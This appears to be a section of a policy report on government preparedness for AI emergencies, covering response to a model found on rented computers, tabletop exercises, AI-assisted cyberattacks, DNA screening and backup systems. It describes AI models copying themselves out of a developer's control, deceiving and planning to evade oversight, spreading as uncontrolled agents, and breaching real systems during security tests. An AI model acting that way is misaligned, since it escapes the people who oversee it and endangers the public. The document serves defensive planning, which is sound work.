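These results are weak evidence about priorities. Mengesha and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves, and rated each function no more than twice. They say the ranking is tentative, and the other 52 functions could change it. The wording of a function may also affect its rank. "Mobilise institutions" is broad enough to help in almost any crisis, while an order to one kind of company will seem useful in fewer.

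Adding more raters would not remove some of the method's limits. Planners avoid forecasting by counting every scenario equally, but they still implicitly weight the results when they choose which scenarios to include. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, so each country still has to check what its own government can do. And the method does not show when to start building a function.

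Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive steps. A government should decide in advance which institution leads in each kind of crisis, and it should check its working contacts with AI developers, cloud companies and allied regulators. They cite research on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, when officials built such networks only after each crisis had begun.

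### A model on rented computers

A developer's unreleased model could be found running on rented computers in two countries. A thief may have put it there, or the model may have copied itself. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined both kinds of emergency in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, when few officials had considered them. They noted that the US government's National Preparedness Report did not include AI risks. Many of their ten recommendations concern questions that would come up in the first hours of an emergency.

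The developer has the best chance of noticing that a model has escaped or been stolen, because it can watch for weights leaving its systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven signs that a model may be slipping out of control, including deception and secret plans to evade oversight. These could warn of a runaway model, but not of a theft. If the developer misses the escape or theft, the cloud company may notice a new customer renting an unusual number of chips, though it may not know what the customer is running. If neither notices, the first sign may be an attack on someone else.

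An engineer who discovers at night that a model has escaped needs one number to call. Wasil and colleagues proposed a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency, and a dedicated unit that would alert national security officials. Even California's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent reports may be too long, because a runaway model could do a lot in a day. The person who takes the call also has to know which agency is in charge, because the agencies responsible for cybersecurity, intelligence and AI testing could each claim the case or leave it to another.

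**Who can order a shutdown?** The quickest way to shut the model down is for the cloud company to close the account itself. If it hesitates, officials need a legal power to compel it, and few governments have one written for this purpose. A shutdown can also destroy evidence of who was responsible, so investigators should first save a copy of what the computers were doing, if they can do so quickly. They should not assume the emergency is over, because a thief may have other copies. This is why both Wasil and colleagues and Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, strongly emphasize protecting the model's weights beforehand.

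**Who speaks to other countries?** The second set of computers is abroad, where the first government's orders have no force, so its officials need a counterpart there who can reach the local cloud company at any hour. Someone senior also has to explain to other governments what is happening before they mistake the model's activity for a deliberate attack.

The next table gives invented times for these steps.

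| Step | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| The developer discovers the escape | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| The right official hears about it | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| The first cloud company shuts the model down | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| The second country does the same | 36 hours | 5 hours |
| **Total if the steps happen in sequence** | **72 hours** | **12 hours** |

A plan that left out the foreign contacts would still take 43 hours. If officials called the other country at the same time as the first cloud company, the whole response would take 8 hours. Most of the improvement comes from knowing whom to call and having the documents ready, and neither depends on better AI.

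### What exercises can find

Rehearsing a written plan is the easiest way to find out whether it has faults, such as telephone numbers that nobody answers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times with different participants. Each run took two hours and was designed for 10 to 16 people, who played senior US national security officials advising the president.

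In the first half, a huge cyberattack was under way and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set about a week later, officials learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had no known motive and were spreading through computer networks worldwide.

The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. They therefore wanted to know quickly who was responsible. They also asked for three things that they thought the government would need beforehand:

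- experts who could rapidly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, probably with help from AI companies;
- secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure;
- a detailed plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. This view is partly a result of the scenario, which began with the agents already widespread. The exercise also tested people's judgement in a discussion, so it couldn't show whether a cloud company would obey an order in a real emergency. It was better at identifying missing functions than at measuring how well the existing ones work.

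Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that AI executives are planning for the aftermath of a disaster. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), the disaster they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that knocks out services such as banking or the internet, and companies are rehearsing for how the public and Washington might turn against them. Companies have good reason to prepare for that anger, but such a rehearsal would not show whether their staff could help contain the attack.

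An exercise is useful only if someone acts on the result. Hallett found that British officials had not learned enough from past exercises. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* therefore calls for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published results, so that outsiders can check whether anything has changed.

Three years between exercises would be far too long for AI. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the hacking tasks that models can complete would be about 200 times as long by the next exercise. A two-hour format like RAND's is short enough to repeat after every major model release.

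### Defences outside the AI companies

Emergency plans apply once an attack has begun. Other defences can stop an attack from succeeding or reduce the damage, and most of the people who must build them do not work on AI.

#### Patching and basic security

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using programs that let AI agents carry out attacks. Security professionals had originally developed these programs to test their own defences. The attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

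The agents worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. This includes installing updates promptly, removing forgotten passwords and access keys, and taking unnecessary systems off the internet. The agents were also "noisy", which made them easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

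This is encouraging for defenders, but it describes the attackers of autumn 2026, many of whom used models well behind the best. A week later, when AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its Zero Energy network, the NCSC told organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Good practice will probably still be worthwhile as attackers get better models, but it may stop a smaller share of attacks.

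Many organisations will struggle to patch that quickly. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) had already warned them to expect a wave of fixes for problems that had built up over decades. By November, large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, gave these figures in a speech (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

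Outside help may also be scarce. Kobie (2026) reports that some security companies are turning away clients because they can't keep up with the rise in attacks, though others disagree that there is a shortage. A hospital that waits until it is attacked to look for help may not find any.

Defenders also cannot simply hand the work to AI. David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Ideas for autonomous defensive systems were not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, but a defender's agent might disconnect a working hospital.

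Defenders had about three months' warning before the rise in attacks began. In June, the intelligence agencies of Britain, the United States and three allies warned that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The NCSC announced the rise towards the end of November, so an organisation that waited for proof of more attacks before preparing would have lost about five months.

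#### DNA screening and disease surveillance

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to obtain the DNA first. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. These checks work whether the customer learned what to order from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

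Attackers can try to avoid DNA order screening by altering a sequence, splitting an order between several suppliers or finding a supplier that doesn't screen. If nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, a well-informed attacker will use the tenth. Extending screening to every supplier may therefore achieve more than improving the software at those that already screen. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA need similar checks.

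Disease surveillance is meant to detect attacks that screening misses. Laboratories can look for unusual viruses in sewage and in samples from hospital patients. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier means responding when there are one-eighth as many cases. But a country that can't test people and trace their contacts could waste those 12 days.

#### Incident reports and backup systems

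Incident reports let one organisation learn from another's failure. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A quick, detailed report of the first incident might have led the other companies to check their own test environments.

Reporting laws are often written on the assumption that the authority receiving the reports can act on them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it must be able to identify the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage. An agency that collects reports but has no technical staff may end up only recording disasters it could not prevent.

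Backup systems reduce the damage when everything else fails. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and practises working on paper can treat patients while its computers are down. Backups also make a drastic response easier to order. A minister may hesitate to shut down a data centre that hospitals depend on, but will hesitate much less if the hospitals can manage without it for two days.

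### What to build first

Mengesha and colleagues apply the no-regret rule only to crisis scenarios, so a function can pass in every scenario and still be worthless if no crisis comes. A fully no-regret measure must also be worth its cost in a future without the danger. The table compares the main measures on that basis. The times and costs are rough and will vary between countries.

| Measure | Time to build | Cost | Who must act | Value if the danger never comes |
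|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a lead agency for each kind of AI emergency | Days to weeks | Very low | Head of government | Some: clearer responsibility in other technology failures |
| Emergency contacts at developers, cloud companies and foreign agencies | Weeks to months | Low | Lead agency and companies | Some: useful in ordinary cyberattacks |
| A response plan and regular exercises | Months, then repeated | Low | Ministers, agencies and companies | Some: practice for other crises |
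| Basic security and fast patching | Months, then continuous | Moderate; heavy for small organisations | Every organisation and its software suppliers | High: prevents ordinary crime |
| DNA order screening | Months for one supplier, years for all | Low to moderate | DNA suppliers and legislators | Some: prevents misuse that doesn't involve AI |
| Incident reporting with staff to follow it up | One to two years | Moderate | Legislators, developers and a regulator | Some: fewer ordinary AI failures |
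| A government team that can analyse unfamiliar models | A year or more | Moderate | Government, with help from companies | Some: better advice on buying and using AI |
| Disease surveillance and expandable testing | Years | High | Health agencies and laboratories | High: helps against natural outbreaks |
| Backup systems for hospitals, power and water | Years | High | Operators and governments | High: useful in storms, accidents and ordinary attacks |
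| A legal power to shut down a model | One to five years | Little money, but a risk of abuse | Legislators and courts | Very little |

A government can begin the measures in the first three rows this month, since they need hardly any money and no new law. It should also start early on disease surveillance and backup systems, because they take years and would be useful even if AI never caused a disaster. A shutdown power is harder to justify this way because its value depends almost entirely on the danger being real, but it is also one of the hardest measures to create properly once an emergency has begun.
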